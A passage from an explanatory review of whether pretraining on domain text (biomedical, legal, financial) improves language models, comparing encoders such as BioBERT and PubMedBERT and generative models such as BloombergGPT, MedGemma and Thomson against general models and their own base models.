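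One attempt to repeat part of this work failed. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Transformer-Based Language Models in the Biomedical Domain*, Grouchy, Jain and colleagues (2021) continued pretraining BERT on PubMed abstracts, using a shared computing cluster where higher-priority users could interrupt their jobs. On average, their model did worse than plain BERT on three entity datasets and slightly better in question answering, and they doubted that the improvement was worth the cost. Its score on the NCBI Disease dataset was 80.3, more than 9 points below the published BioBERT score. When Gu and colleagues tested the released BioBERT with their own fine-tuning procedure, it scored 89.1 on that dataset and BERT scored 85.9. The problem was therefore probably in how Grouchy, Jain and colleagues trained or fine-tuned their model. Still, the result suggests that a team with limited computing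 power may not get the published gains.

### SciBERT: a scientific vocabulary

Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019) trained SciBERT on the full text of 1.14 million papers, 82% biomedical and 18% from computer science. The papers contained 3.17 billion tokens, about as many as BERT's corpus, so SciBERT did not benefit from a larger corpus. The team also built a 30,000-token vocabulary from the papers, and only 42% of its tokens were also in BERT's vocabulary.

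After fine-tuning, SciBERT averaged 79.27 over the test datasets, compared with 77.16 for BERT, a gain of 2.11 points. The gain was 1.92 on biomedical tasks and 3.55 on computer science tasks, even though computer science supplied under a fifth of the papers SciBERT was pretrained on. On tasks that covered several fields, including economics and politics, the gain was only 0.49.

To find out how much the vocabulary contributed, the team trained another version that started from BERT and kept BERT's vocabulary. The version with the scientific vocabulary scored 0.60 points higher on average, and 0.76 higher on biomedical tasks. It also started from random parameters, so the 0.60 points reflect both changes. That leaves about 1.5 of the 2.11 points for the scientific text alone, and Beltagy and colleagues also suspected that the corpus mattered most.

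Fine-tuning made a larger difference than the choice of corpus. With its encoder's parameters frozen and only a separate classifier trained on top, SciBERT averaged 76.01, lower than a fully fine-tuned BERT.

The paper also compares SciBERT with BioBERT's published scores, but scores from different papers are often not comparable, even when the dataset has the same name. On the chemical–protein dataset ChemProt, SciBERT scored 83.64 and BioBERT 76.68. Plain BERT also scored higher in the SciBERT team's tests (79.14) than in the BioBERT team's (73.74), so most of the 7-point gap must come from how the two teams prepared or scored the data. When Gu and colleagues tested both models with one procedure, BioBERT was slightly ahead, at 76.1 against 75.2.

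### PubMedBERT: only PubMed, with whole medical words

Gu and colleagues at Microsoft Research questioned the assumption behind BioBERT that a general model is a useful starting point, so they pretrained PubMedBERT only on biomedical text, with a biomedical vocabulary.

The models' vocabularies differ mainly on rarer terms. BERT and BioBERT split "lymphoma" into l-ym-ph-oma and "acetyltransferase", an enzyme, into ace-ty-lt-ran-sf-eras-e. SciBERT keeps "lymphoma" whole and splits the enzyme's name sensibly into acetyl-transferase, but it breaks "naloxone" into nal-oxo-ne. PubMedBERT has a single token for each of these words.

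A domain vocabulary also shortens the input. Switching from BERT's vocabulary to PubMed's cuts the average input from 106.0 pieces to 75.9 in DDI, a dataset about interactions between drugs, and from 702 to 541 in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with accompanying passages. The encoders accept at most 512 pieces at once, so a BioASQ input of average length loses about 27% of its text with BERT's vocabulary and about 5% with PubMed's.

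The team also switched to whole-word masking, which hides all the pieces of a word together, so the model has to use the rest of the sentence to predict them. BERT's original training hides individual pieces. When BERT splits "naloxone" into na-lo-xon-e, a model can easily predict a missing "xon" from the pieces around it.

Earlier teams had tested their models on different datasets, so Gu and colleagues assembled a common benchmark, BLURB. Its 13 datasets cover six types of task: entity recognition, relation extraction, sentence similarity, document classification, question answering, and PICO (finding the participants, treatments and outcomes in descriptions of clinical trials). The overall score is calculated by averaging the results within each type and then across the six types, so that entity recognition, which has five datasets, doesn't dominate.

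| Model | Starting point | Pretraining text | BLURB score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Random | Wikipedia and books | 76.11 |
| BlueBERT | BERT | PubMed abstracts and hospital notes | 76.27 |
| RoBERTa | Random | 160 GB of general text, much of it from the web | 76.46 |
| ClinicalBERT | BioBERT | Hospital notes | 77.29 |
| SciBERT | Random | Biomedical and computer science papers | 78.86 |
| BioBERT | BERT | PubMed abstracts | 80.34 |
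| PubMedBERT | Random | PubMed abstracts | 81.16 |

RoBERTa is a general encoder trained on ten times as much text as BERT. The extra text raised the score by only 0.35 points, whereas 21 GB of PubMed abstracts raised it by about 5. BioBERT and PubMedBERT also both beat BERT on all 13 datasets. These results are strong evidence that domain text helped.

The pretraining text had to match the tasks closely, however. BLURB's tasks use research abstracts. Gu and colleagues left out clinical notes because the abbreviated notes that doctors and nurses write differ greatly from abstracts. ClinicalBERT, which is BioBERT trained further on notes from a hospital's intensive care records, scored about 3 points below BioBERT on BLURB. The ranking therefore applies to reading medical literature and does not show which model would work best on patient records.

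### Did starting from a general model do any harm?

PubMedBERT differs from BioBERT in its starting point, vocabulary and masking method, so its 0.82-point lead does not show which of these mattered. Gu and colleagues trained further versions to separate their effects.

One version used PubMed's vocabulary but trained on Wikipedia and books before PubMed, with the same total compute as PubMedBERT. It scored 80.03, which was 1.13 points below PubMedBERT. A version trained only on PubMed with half the compute scored 80.23. The team concluded that general text gave no advantage and that the training time would have been better used on biomedical text.

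Masking mattered about as much. Without whole-word masking, PubMedBERT scored 79.62, below BioBERT's 80.34. A model that started from BERT and kept BERT's vocabulary scored 79.16 with ordinary masking and 79.96 with whole-word masking. The version with ordinary masking was trained in almost the same way as BioBERT but scored 1.18 points lower, so PubMedBERT's 0.82-point lead over BioBERT is not very convincing.

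Purer text was not always better either. Adding full-text articles made PubMedBERT's corpus about five times as large but slightly lowered its score, to 81.01. With 60% more training, the score rose to 81.50, the highest of these results. Gu and colleagues suggest that full articles are noisier than abstracts and need more training before they become useful.

Repeating BLURB's averaging shows where PubMedBERT's leads came from. A sixth of its lead on each type of task counts towards its lead in the overall score.

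| Type of task | Test examples per dataset | Part of the 0.82-point lead over BioBERT | Part of the 1.13-point lead over a general start with PubMed's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition | 960 to 8,662 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| PICO | 16,364 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Relation extraction | 534 to 15,745 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Sentence similarity | 20 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Document classification | 371 | 0.13 | −0.14 |
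| Question answering | 140 and 500 | −0.08 | 0.80 |

More than half of PubMedBERT's lead over BioBERT in the average score comes from BIOSSES, the sentence similarity dataset. Without BIOSSES, its average lead on the other five task types is 0.43 points. The BIOSSES score is the correlation between a model's similarity ratings and those of experts, multiplied by 100. PubMedBERT scored 92.3 and BioBERT 89.5. The test set has only 20 sentence pairs, so a model with a true score of 92 could easily get anything from 87 to 95. Both models rated the same pairs, which makes the comparison somewhat steadier, but a different 20 pairs could still have changed the gap considerably.

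PubMedBERT's lead over the model that started from general-domain pretraining is even more concentrated. Question answering accounts for 0.80 points and BIOSSES for 0.40, while the differences on the other four task types nearly cancel out. Most of the question-answering gain comes from BioASQ, where PubMedBERT scored 87.56 and the other model 79.00. That is a difference of 12 answers out of 140, and an accuracy of about 85% on a test of this size has a standard error of 3 points. Gu and colleagues averaged ten fine-tuning runs, which reduces the effect of chance in training but not the sampling error from having so few questions.

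Fine-tuning choices can also change scores on these small tests as much as pretraining does. In *Fine-Tuning Large Neural Language Models for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, Tinn, Cheng and colleagues (2021), from the same Microsoft team, changed how they labelled PubMedBERT's input for PubMedQA, the other question-answering dataset. BERT normally gives question tokens one label and passage tokens another. Giving both the same label raised PubMedBERT's score from 55.84 to 63.92. That change alone adds 0.67 points to the overall benchmark score, nearly as much as PubMedBERT's whole lead over BioBERT. In another experiment, keeping the encoder's lower layers fixed during fine-tuning raised the question-answering average from 71.7 to 76.3. Tinn and colleagues nevertheless found that models with a domain vocabulary and domain pretraining were generally more stable to fine-tune, a practical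 advantage that average scores may not show.

The larger tests give some better evidence for PubMedBERT. It beat BioBERT on 11 of the 13 datasets, including all three in relation extraction, by an average of 1.4 points. But the two models differ in three ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining on general text first. PubMedBERT was also ahead on ten datasets against a model that had the same vocabulary but started with general text, though on six of them by less than half a point. The results show that starting with general text was unnecessary in biomedicine, but they give much weaker evidence that it did harm.

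The comparisons at equal compute include the computation used for general pretraining, but a developer who downloads BERT does not have to repeat that stage. BioBERT's biomedical stage and the half-compute version of PubMedBERT each took about as much computation as training the original BERT. They scored 80.34 and 80.23, so the two approaches performed about equally for a developer with that much compute.

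### Does the domain have to match?

A model with continued pretraining has had more training than the one it started from, and that alone might explain its better scores. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Don't Stop Pretraining*. They continued pretraining RoBERTa separately on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews, and fine-tuned each model on two tasks from its own field. For each task, they also fine-tuned a model that had continued pretraining on unrelated text: reviews for the biomedical tasks, news for the computer science tasks, computer science papers for the news tasks, and biomedical papers for the review tasks.

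| Task | RoBERTa | Continued on matching text | Continued on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations (ChemProt) | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Roles of sentences in abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Purpose of citations | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Relations in computer science | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| Partisan news | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
| Topics of news stories | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
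| Helpfulness of reviews | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Opinions in film reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

Extra training on text that matched the task raised scores on seven of the eight tasks and made no difference on the other. Unrelated text lowered scores on five, so extra training alone does not explain the gains. Unrelated text helped on both computer science tasks, perhaps because any extra training was useful there. The largest changes were on small test sets, one with 139 citations and one with 65 news articles, but ChemProt has 3,469 test examples and shows the same pattern.

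The gains were largest where the new text was least like RoBERTa's original corpus. Gururangan and colleagues compared the 10,000 most common words in each field and found that news and reviews overlapped strongly with the general corpus, while the two kinds of scientific paper did not. Continued pretraining cut the loss on unseen biomedical papers from 1.32 to 0.99. On news, which RoBERTa had already been trained on extensively, the loss rose slightly, from 1.08 to 1.16.

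They also tried a much smaller and more focused corpus, the task's own training texts without the labels. Pretraining on these texts for 100 passes raised the ChemProt score from 81.9 to 82.6, and it worked better than continued pretraining on text from the whole field on five of the eight tasks. Pretraining on the field's text first and the task's texts afterwards gave the best result on most tasks. A developer without millions of domain documents can therefore still gain something by pretraining on a few thousand texts from the task itself.

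Law had seemed to be an exception, because several teams had trained encoders on legal text and gained little, even though lawyers regard legal language as highly distinctive. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Pretraining Help?*, suspected that the tests were too easy, and built a harder one, CaseHOLD, from American court opinions. Each of its 53,137 questions shows a passage that cites an earlier case, with the summary of that case's holding (the legal rule the court applied to the facts) removed. The model has to choose the right summary from five similar ones. A law student scored 94% on an early version.

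The team pretrained a model on 3.4 million court decisions and also trained BERT for a second million steps on Wikipedia to measure the effect of longer training.

| Model | General steps | Legal steps | CaseHOLD | Unfair contract terms | Overruled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 million | 0 | 61.3 | 72.2 | 95.8 |
| BERT, trained twice as long | 2 million | 0 | 62.3 | 77.3 | 95.8 |
| Continued on case law | 1 million | 1 million | 68.0 | 75.0 | 96.3 |
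| From scratch, legal vocabulary | 0 | 2 million | 69.5 | 78.7 | 97.4 |

On CaseHOLD, another million training steps on Wikipedia added 1.0 point, while a million steps on case law added 6.7. For contract terms, Wikipedia helped more than case law. Without the BERT trained longer on Wikipedia, the team would have credited legal text with a 2.8-point gain there that really came from more training. Court opinions also discuss contracts but are not written like them. The third task, recognising sentences in which a court overrules an earlier case, was too easy to show much difference, because judges tend to use explicit words such as "overrule" and "disapprove".

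Zheng and colleagues also reduced the number of CaseHOLD questions used for fine-tuning and found that legal pretraining helped most with the fewest examples, and less as they added more. Pretraining on text from the field is therefore most valuable where paying experts to label thousands of documents is too expensive, as is common in law and medicine.

CaseHOLD also provides better evidence for training from scratch than BLURB does. The 1.5-point advantage over continued pretraining is based on tens of thousands of questions, and the margins of error do not overlap. But the model trained from scratch also had a legal vocabulary and twice as many steps on legal text, so the experiment does not show that starting with general pretraining held the other model back.

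### Biomedical encoders in 2025 and 2026

Encoders remain in use because they take little compute to run, and many systems use them to find documents for a generative model. Older encoders based on BERT are seriously limited with medical records because they accept at most 512 tokens, and a discharge summary can be thousands of tokens long.

Most newer biomedical encoders therefore start from ModernBERT, a general encoder released in 2024 that reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. BioClinical ModernBERT (Sounack, Davis and colleagues, 2025) is ModernBERT further pretrained on 50.7 billion tokens of biomedical papers and 2.8 billion tokens of clinical text. The first phase of this training mixed papers with clinical text, and the second used clinical text alone. Including clinical text from the start was meant to limit forgetting later, and the smaller model's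 ChemProt score fell by only 0.3 points during the second phase. By comparison, ClinicalBERT scored 1.2 points below BioBERT on ChemProt.

General encoders had become much better by then. In tests by Sounack and colleagues, plain ModernBERT matched BioBERT's 89.5 on ChemProt without any biomedical pretraining, and BioClinical ModernBERT scored 89.9. The differences were much larger on Phenotype, which involves identifying a patient's conditions from long hospital notes. BioBERT scored 26.6, ModernBERT 48.4 and BioClinical ModernBERT 58.1. Much of ModernBERT's gain over BioBERT presumably comes from processing more of each note, but BioClinical ModernBERT's further 9.7 points come from domain text, because it has the same design as ModernBERT.

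*Clinical ModernBERT* (2025) describes adding clinical tokens to the general model's vocabulary and continuing pretraining on 13 billion tokens, a compromise meant to keep common medical terms whole without training a new model from scratch. Sounack and colleagues found that the model scored 86.9 on ChemProt, below plain ModernBERT. They point out that it was trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, so the low score may have little to do with the vocabulary.

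PubMedBERT is still competitive on the kind of text it was built for. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, compared it with newer models on 11 English tasks. Their own new models start from ModernBERT, train on biomedical text by predicting the next token, and then return to predicting masked words for a shorter period. These models averaged between 77.8 and 78.7, while PubMedBERT and BioClinical ModernBERT both averaged 77.0 and plain ModernBERT 74.9. But on the six tasks from the BigBIO collection, which mostly use short passages, PubMedBERT's average works out at 80.1, compared with 79.8 for the best new model, which has three times as many parameters, and 77.4 for BioClinical ModernBERT. The new models are ahead overall because of clinical tasks such as Phenotype, where they scored about 61 and PubMedBERT scored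 52.0.

This result favours training from scratch more than the original comparison with BioBERT did, although the models also differ in design, vocabulary and the amount of clinical text they were trained on. Touchent and de la Clergerie offer another reason why continued pretraining now brings only modest gains in English. ModernBERT's general corpus included scientific literature, so the model had probably already learned much of what the biomedical stage would teach. Their new training method helped more in French, where the general model had been trained only on web text, without biomedical sources.

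The ranking of the older encoders also depends on the task. *CaresAI at CT-DEB26* (2026) used them to predict dosing errors from descriptions of clinical trials, and scored each model by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen trial with an error above one without. BioBERT scored 0.794, PubMedBERT 0.775 and ClinicalBERT 0.764, whereas PubMedBERT scored higher than BioBERT on BLURB.

Some developers still train from scratch. Huang, Sun and colleagues (*Where Does the Signal Live?*, 2026) built DoctoBERT, a family of French medical encoders, for the healthcare company Doctolib. They gave the models their own vocabulary, as PubMedBERT's developers did, but took the training text from the web. A classifier picked out medical pages from three large general corpora, keeping less than 10% of each. Models trained on these pages with no further filtering did about as well as models trained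 on a curated French medical corpus, and better than models trained on PubMed abstracts translated into French.

The team then compared filters for the pages and found that the usual one, for educational value, helped less than a simple measure of medical density, the share of a page's characters that belong to medical terms. Pages written for students tend to use everyday words, so an encoder that learns by filling in hidden words sees fewer technical terms per page. Scores were scaled so that the worst model tested on each task got 0 and the best got 100. Models trained on unfiltered pages averaged 45, those trained on educational pages 59, those trained on medically dense pages 78, and those trained on pages that passed both filters 81. The standard errors are large, at up to 15 points for the unfiltered pages, but the advantage of dense pages is larger. For the final corpus, the team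 also had a language model rewrite pages more densely and told it not to invent medical facts.

One of the two DoctoBERT models had the highest overall score on a public French benchmark and led on five of its seven tasks. The other came first on Doctolib's own test, which uses real consultation summaries and patient records, but the differences between the 11 encoders were small. It had an F1 of 79.4, and the better of the two general French models reached 78.6. DrBERT, an earlier French encoder trained from scratch on curated medical text, scored lowest at 77.3.

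## Do domain-trained generative models beat general ones?

Generative models can rarely be compared as cleanly as the encoders. The best general models are usually much larger than the specialised ones, and their developers seldom disclose the training data, so a "general" model may have been trained on most of the specialist literature. Most have also had post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Because of these differences, a specialised model can lose to a general one even if its domain text helped, or win for reasons unrelated to its corpus. The most informative comparison is therefore between a specialised model and the general model it was built from, but the first well-known comparison, in finance, was not of this kind.

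### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

Wu and colleagues trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model, from scratch. Their collection held 363 billion tokens of financial text, from archives that Bloomberg's analysts had curated, and 345 billion of general text. They stopped after 569 billion tokens, about 80% of one pass, because the loss on held-out text was no longer falling. They compared the model with three open general models of the time: GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), OPT (66 billion) and BLOOM (176 billion).

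A few months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the same public datasets. The first row below gives the percentage of correct answers, and the others give F1 scores.

| Task | BloombergGPT | Best of the three open models | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about earnings reports (ConvFinQA) | 43.4 | 36.3 | 59.9 | 76.5 |
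| Sentiment towards a named company (FiQA) | 75.1 | 53.1 | 78.3 | 88.1 |
| Sentiment of financial news (PhraseBank) | 51.1 | 50.3 | 79 | 86 |
| Content of headlines about gold | 82.2 | 79.4 | 74.8 | 86.0 |
| Names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 61.0 | 51.5 | 56.7 |

BloombergGPT beat all three open models on four of the five tasks and practically tied with GPT-NeoX on the fifth. BLOOM was trained with more than twice as much compute as BloombergGPT but scored lower on every task, which suggests that the financial text helped. However, all five tasks are in English, and only about a third of BLOOM's training text was in English.

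The lead was far larger on some of Bloomberg's own tests. In one, the model had to judge whether a news story was likely to raise or lower investors' long-term confidence in a company. BloombergGPT scored 79.6 and the best open model scored 21.0. On the same task with social media posts, though, the scores were 72.4 and 71.4. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that BloombergGPT's training data probably included unlabelled copies of the test material.

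GPT-4 then beat BloombergGPT on four of the five public tasks. Its widest lead in reasoning was 33 points on ConvFinQA, where a model answers a series of linked questions by calculating from the text and tables of an earnings report. Financial experts score 89.4 on this dataset and people without financial training score 46.9, slightly above BloombergGPT. GPT-4 did worse than BloombergGPT only at picking out names, and a much older kind of statistical model beat both with a score of 82.7 after training on agreements similar to those in the test. A fine-tuned BERT scored 95.4 on the headlines about gold, also well above GPT-4. For a narrow labelling job with plenty of labelled examples, a small model trained on that job was still the best choice.

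These results are weak evidence on whether financial text is worth adding. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's size may explain its lead, but OpenAI has not published the model's parameter count, training compute or corpus, and the corpus may well include financial reports. GPT-4 was also post-trained with human feedback, unlike BloombergGPT. Li and colleagues expect such feedback to help more with answering questions than with labelling names, which fits the pattern in the table. A smaller problem is that the BloombergGPT scores come from Bloomberg's paper, whose team drew its own test samples for the two sentiment datasets, so the models may not have been tested on exactly the same sentences.

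A clean test of domain training would compare BloombergGPT with a second 50-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute on general text alone. Training that second model would take a lot of compute, since BloombergGPT's own training run took about 53 days. The finance results do show that a general model released in the same month was better at most of the public tasks, even though Bloomberg had trained its model on an exceptional private archive.

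### Medical models against their own base models

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) controls for model size by comparing ten medical language models with the general models they came from. The models in each pair have the same design and number of parameters, between 7 and 70 billion, and differ only in the extra medical training. For most of the ten, that training relied on PubMed articles. Some developers added clinical guidelines, flashcards or medical questions with answers.

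Small changes in a prompt can shift a model's score considerably, and the best prompt for one model is rarely the best for another, so the researchers chose a prompt for each model separately. They tried 110 combinations of 11 layouts and 10 sets of three solved examples, and used the one that scored highest on a set of validation questions. If a medical model's developers had recommended a layout, the researchers used it and varied only the examples.

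They then tested whether the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. For each pair of models and each dataset, they randomly drew as many questions as the test set contained, allowing repeats, and calculated the difference in accuracy on them. They did this 10,000 times. The medical model won if the middle 95% of the differences were all above zero, lost if they were all below zero, and tied otherwise.

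| Questions | Set-up | Medical model won | Tied | Medical model lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | No examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | No examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge | After fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | After fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

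Without fine-tuning, the medical models lost to their base models more often than they beat them in every set-up. Only BioMistral-7B consistently beat its base model on medical-knowledge questions, but its scores were low in absolute terms.

The 56.7% in the fourth row is the most striking figure, but it comes from only 30 comparisons, of which the ten medical models won 8, tied 5 and lost 17. Only three of the eight clinical datasets remained, because full-length hospital notes left no room in the prompt for solved examples. In two of those three, the task is to work out what an abbreviation means.

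Many of the losses also had more to do with the form of an answer than with medicine. The scoring software accepted a reply only if it exactly matched one of the options, so a model that added extra text or repeated the whole list got no credit. When the researchers restricted the models to producing an option letter, losses on knowledge questions asked without examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and wins rose from 9.0% to 16.9%. BioMedGPT-LM-7B had lost on every clinical dataset when it could write freely, but with restricted output and no examples it won on half of them. Training on medical articles had apparently weakened its ability to reply in the expected form. Even with restricted output, more than two thirds of the comparisons on knowledge questions were ties.

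The reverse can also happen. Without examples in the prompt, two of the medical models, Med42-v1-70B and Clinical-Camel-70B, beat their base model, Llama-2-70B, on 75% and 87.5% of the clinical-note datasets. Llama-2-70B had no instruction training, whereas both medical models had been trained partly on conversational text. Jeong and colleagues suspect that this text taught them how to reply, and that the figures exaggerate the gain from medical training. When the prompt included three examples to show the base model what a reply looks like, Clinical-Camel won on none of the three remaining datasets.

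Fine-tuning both models of each pair on the dataset's own questions removed most of these difficulties. The medical models then never lost to the general ones on medical knowledge, and their accuracy was 1.6 points higher on average. On clinical notes, nine comparisons in ten were ties. So the extra text had given the models a little usable medical knowledge, of the kind found in exams and journals. ClinicalBERT, an encoder trained on hospital notes, had shown the opposite mismatch between training text and test.

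The developers of these models had reported larger gains because some had not compared their model with its base, and others had used one prompt for every model. Jeong and colleagues reproduced these gains by choosing the prompt to suit only the medical model and counting any advantage in raw accuracy as a win. On knowledge questions with no examples in the prompt, the medical models' win rate rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. The best prompts for two models can differ in only minor ways. On one dataset, Clinical-Camel did best with asterisks around the word "Question", and Llama-2-70B did best with hash signs in front of it.

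The study covers only questions with fixed answer options, so it does not test whether medical training helps a model write better discharge plans or letters to patients. The researchers fine-tuned the models by training small add-on matrices while leaving the original parameters unchanged. Full fine-tuning might have given different results. The newest base models in the study, from the Llama 3 family, date from 2024.

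### MedGemma and the effect of post-training

Medical models did better in a more recent comparison. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, 19 of which have answers that software can check. It combined the results into a win rate, a weighted average that shows how a model compares with the others. Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters had a win rate of 0.461, and MedGemma, its medical version, had 0.502. For the versions with 4 billion parameters, the win rates were 0.321 and 0.378. MedGemma outperformed Gemma 3 on most of the benchmarks.

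However, MedGemma also had medical post-training, so comparing it with Gemma cannot show how much of the gain came from pretraining on medical text. Training on medical question answering could raise scores on exam-style benchmarks without additional pretraining.

The scoring also differed. Warner and colleagues noticed that small models and medically fine-tuned ones often gave a correct answer in the wrong format, so they accepted the option letter, the text of the answer or both. This removes much of the penalty that Jeong and colleagues' medical models received when they generated answers freely. It probably measures medical knowledge better, though the stricter scoring is closer to the conditions a developer works under when other software has to read the model's output.

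The same two models scored almost the same on a test of how well they appraise published studies. *CareMedEval dataset* (Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues, 2025) collects 534 questions from exams in which French medical students do this, for example by identifying a study's main limitation. Several options may be correct, and the strictest score requires a model to select all of them and no others. By this measure, with the full article in the prompt, MedGemma 27B scored 28% and Gemma 3 27B scored 27%. In another pair, the medical model II-Medical-8B scored 13% and the general Qwen3-8B scored 19%, which was the only statistically significant gap between a specialised and a general model.

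The results probably differ from those of *Medmarks* partly because the article already supplies most of the facts. Remembering medicine then helps less than reading closely and understanding statistics, and medical training may add little to either. The models did worst on questions about a study's limitations, where the answer often requires more than the article states.

General models led both tests. On the checkable part of *Medmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a win rate of 0.663, GPT-5.1 0.640 and GPT-5.2 0.624. Medical training had therefore closed about a fifth of the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the leader. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a smaller, publicly downloadable general model, also easily beat MedGemma when set to medium or high reasoning effort, which made it write out more intermediate steps before answering. On the French appraisal questions, GPT-4.1 scored 49% and the general Qwen3-32B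 37%.

The leading models in *Medmarks* all came out in 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. MedGemma's base model is also from 2025. The benchmark therefore shows what medical training added to one generation of models, and a developer choosing a system now would have to repeat the comparison with current models.

### German medical text in small models

A hospital may not be able to use the strongest model. Data-protection rules can make it impractical to send patient records to an outside company, and a model that runs on the hospital's own computers has to be fairly small. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) tests whether further training on German medical text could raise a 7-billion-parameter model to the level of a general 24-billion-parameter one.

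The corpus comes from FineWeb2, a cleaned web crawl with 428 million German documents. The filter worked like FineWeb-Edu's, except that the large language model labelled about 260,000 documents as medical or not. It was told to accept only accurate, scientific text and to reject news stories. A smaller classifier trained on these labels kept 7.3 million documents with 5.1 billion words. In a test against the large model's labels, 95% of the documents the classifier selected were medical, and it found 80% of the medical documents.

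The team continued pretraining three instruction-trained models on this corpus for two passes. The extra training weakened the models' ability to follow instructions, so the team merged each adapted model with its original, combining their parameters in proportions that varied by layer. The table gives average accuracy on four German sets of medical exam questions.

| Model | Original | After German medical text | After merging |
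|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

Doll and colleagues included a control that most such studies lack. They trained another copy of Qwen2.5 7B in the same way on the same amount of randomly chosen German web text, less than 1% of which was medical. Its average score rose from 59.1 to 61.7, compared with 64.9 for the copy trained on medical text. Nearly half of the 5.8-point gain therefore came from training on more German web text, or from more training of any kind. After merging, the random text accounted for over 60% of the gain. On one of the four test sets, a German translation of the American exam questions in MedQA, the random text worked slightly better than the medical text both before and after merging. The medical text helped most on anatomy, raising the score by 8 points, compared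 with 2 for the random text.

GPT-4.1-mini also compared the models' written answers to medical questions without answer options, judging which of two answers was more correct, clear, complete and relevant. The original Qwen2.5 7B won 9% of its contests with the general Mistral Small 24B. The adapted and merged version won 31%, but the general model still won roughly two contests out of three. The adapted Qwen won 66% of its contests with the original Qwen.

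At 24 billion parameters, the adapted model scored 3 points higher than its original on the exam questions but lost to it when GPT-4.1-mini compared their written answers. The researchers think the merging method or its settings may not suit a larger model. A developer who looked only at the exam scores would have chosen the model whose written answers were judged worse.

Adaptation also made the small models' answers worse in some ways. The original Mistral 7B mixed languages in 12 of 216 answers and the adapted version in 207, though Qwen did not have this problem. Both adapted 7-billion-parameter models left out less but were wordier, probably because they had been trained on long specialist documents. A judge model may score longer answers higher because they look complete, so length could explain some of the higher win rate. No doctors or patients graded the answers, and the written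 questions, like those in MedQA, had been machine-translated into German.

### Law and private archives

Publishers own much of the best commentary on the law, so the value of private text matters for legal models. There is less evidence than in medicine, and the only comparison with a base model comes from Brazil. In *Juru*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2024) further trained Sabiá-2 Small, a general model for Portuguese, on 1.9 billion tokens from reputable Brazilian legal sources. The resulting model did better on law exams and worse on exams in other subjects, also in Portuguese. Since the base model was already proficient in Portuguese, extra training in the language is less likely to explain the legal gain than training in German was to explain the medical one.

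A law firm might accept that trade if it used the model only for law, but legal work often involves other subjects. A dispute over a hospital's accounts requires some knowledge of medicine and accounting. The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model in the same series, built by giving a general model four stages of additional training: first on both general and legal text in Portuguese, then on long documents, then on instructions that included legal tasks, and finally on preferred answers. A better score on a law exam could come from any of these stages.

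The largest recent test of private legal text is Thomson, a commercial model that Thomson Reuters (2026) presented in a launch announcement. The company, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news agency, developed Thomson from an open-source model. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* identifies that model as Qwen 3.5.

 

Thomson Reuters says its own experts validated the training material, which included case law, contracts, tax guidance and Reuters news. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) describes the archive behind it as 175 years of legal, news, tax and accounting material. The training cost $40 million, according to Global Legal Post's *Thomson Reuters launches first proprietary LLM to take on legal AI startups*.

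In a July post on benchmark results, Thomson Reuters (2026) called the model competitive with the leading frontier models at a fraction of their size and cost. The tests ranged from law, tax and accounting to coding and mathematics, and the comparison included Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company had by then used less than 10% of its content in training and expects to improve the model with more. But a comparison with Gemini reflects the strength of the base model, Qwen 3.5, as well as the value of the company's archive. Separating the two would require comparing Thomson with the original Qwen 3.5, as Jeong and colleagues did with medical models, and ideally also with a copy of Qwen 3.5 trained for equally long on public legal text.

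In the legal research test, Thomson could consult Westlaw and Practical Law, the company's legal guidance service, while the general models had to search the open web. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) points out that this comparison mainly tests the sources, and that any of the models would probably have done better with Westlaw. The general models might have matched Thomson with the same access. The owner of a valuable archive may therefore be able to use retrieval instead of training.

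SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters uses its own model, Thomson, as the default for one feature of its legal assistant, high-volume document review, and uses outside frontier models for other tasks. A cheaper model saves the most money on high-volume work, so the company may value Thomson as much for its running costs as for its knowledge of law.

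### Why the results differ

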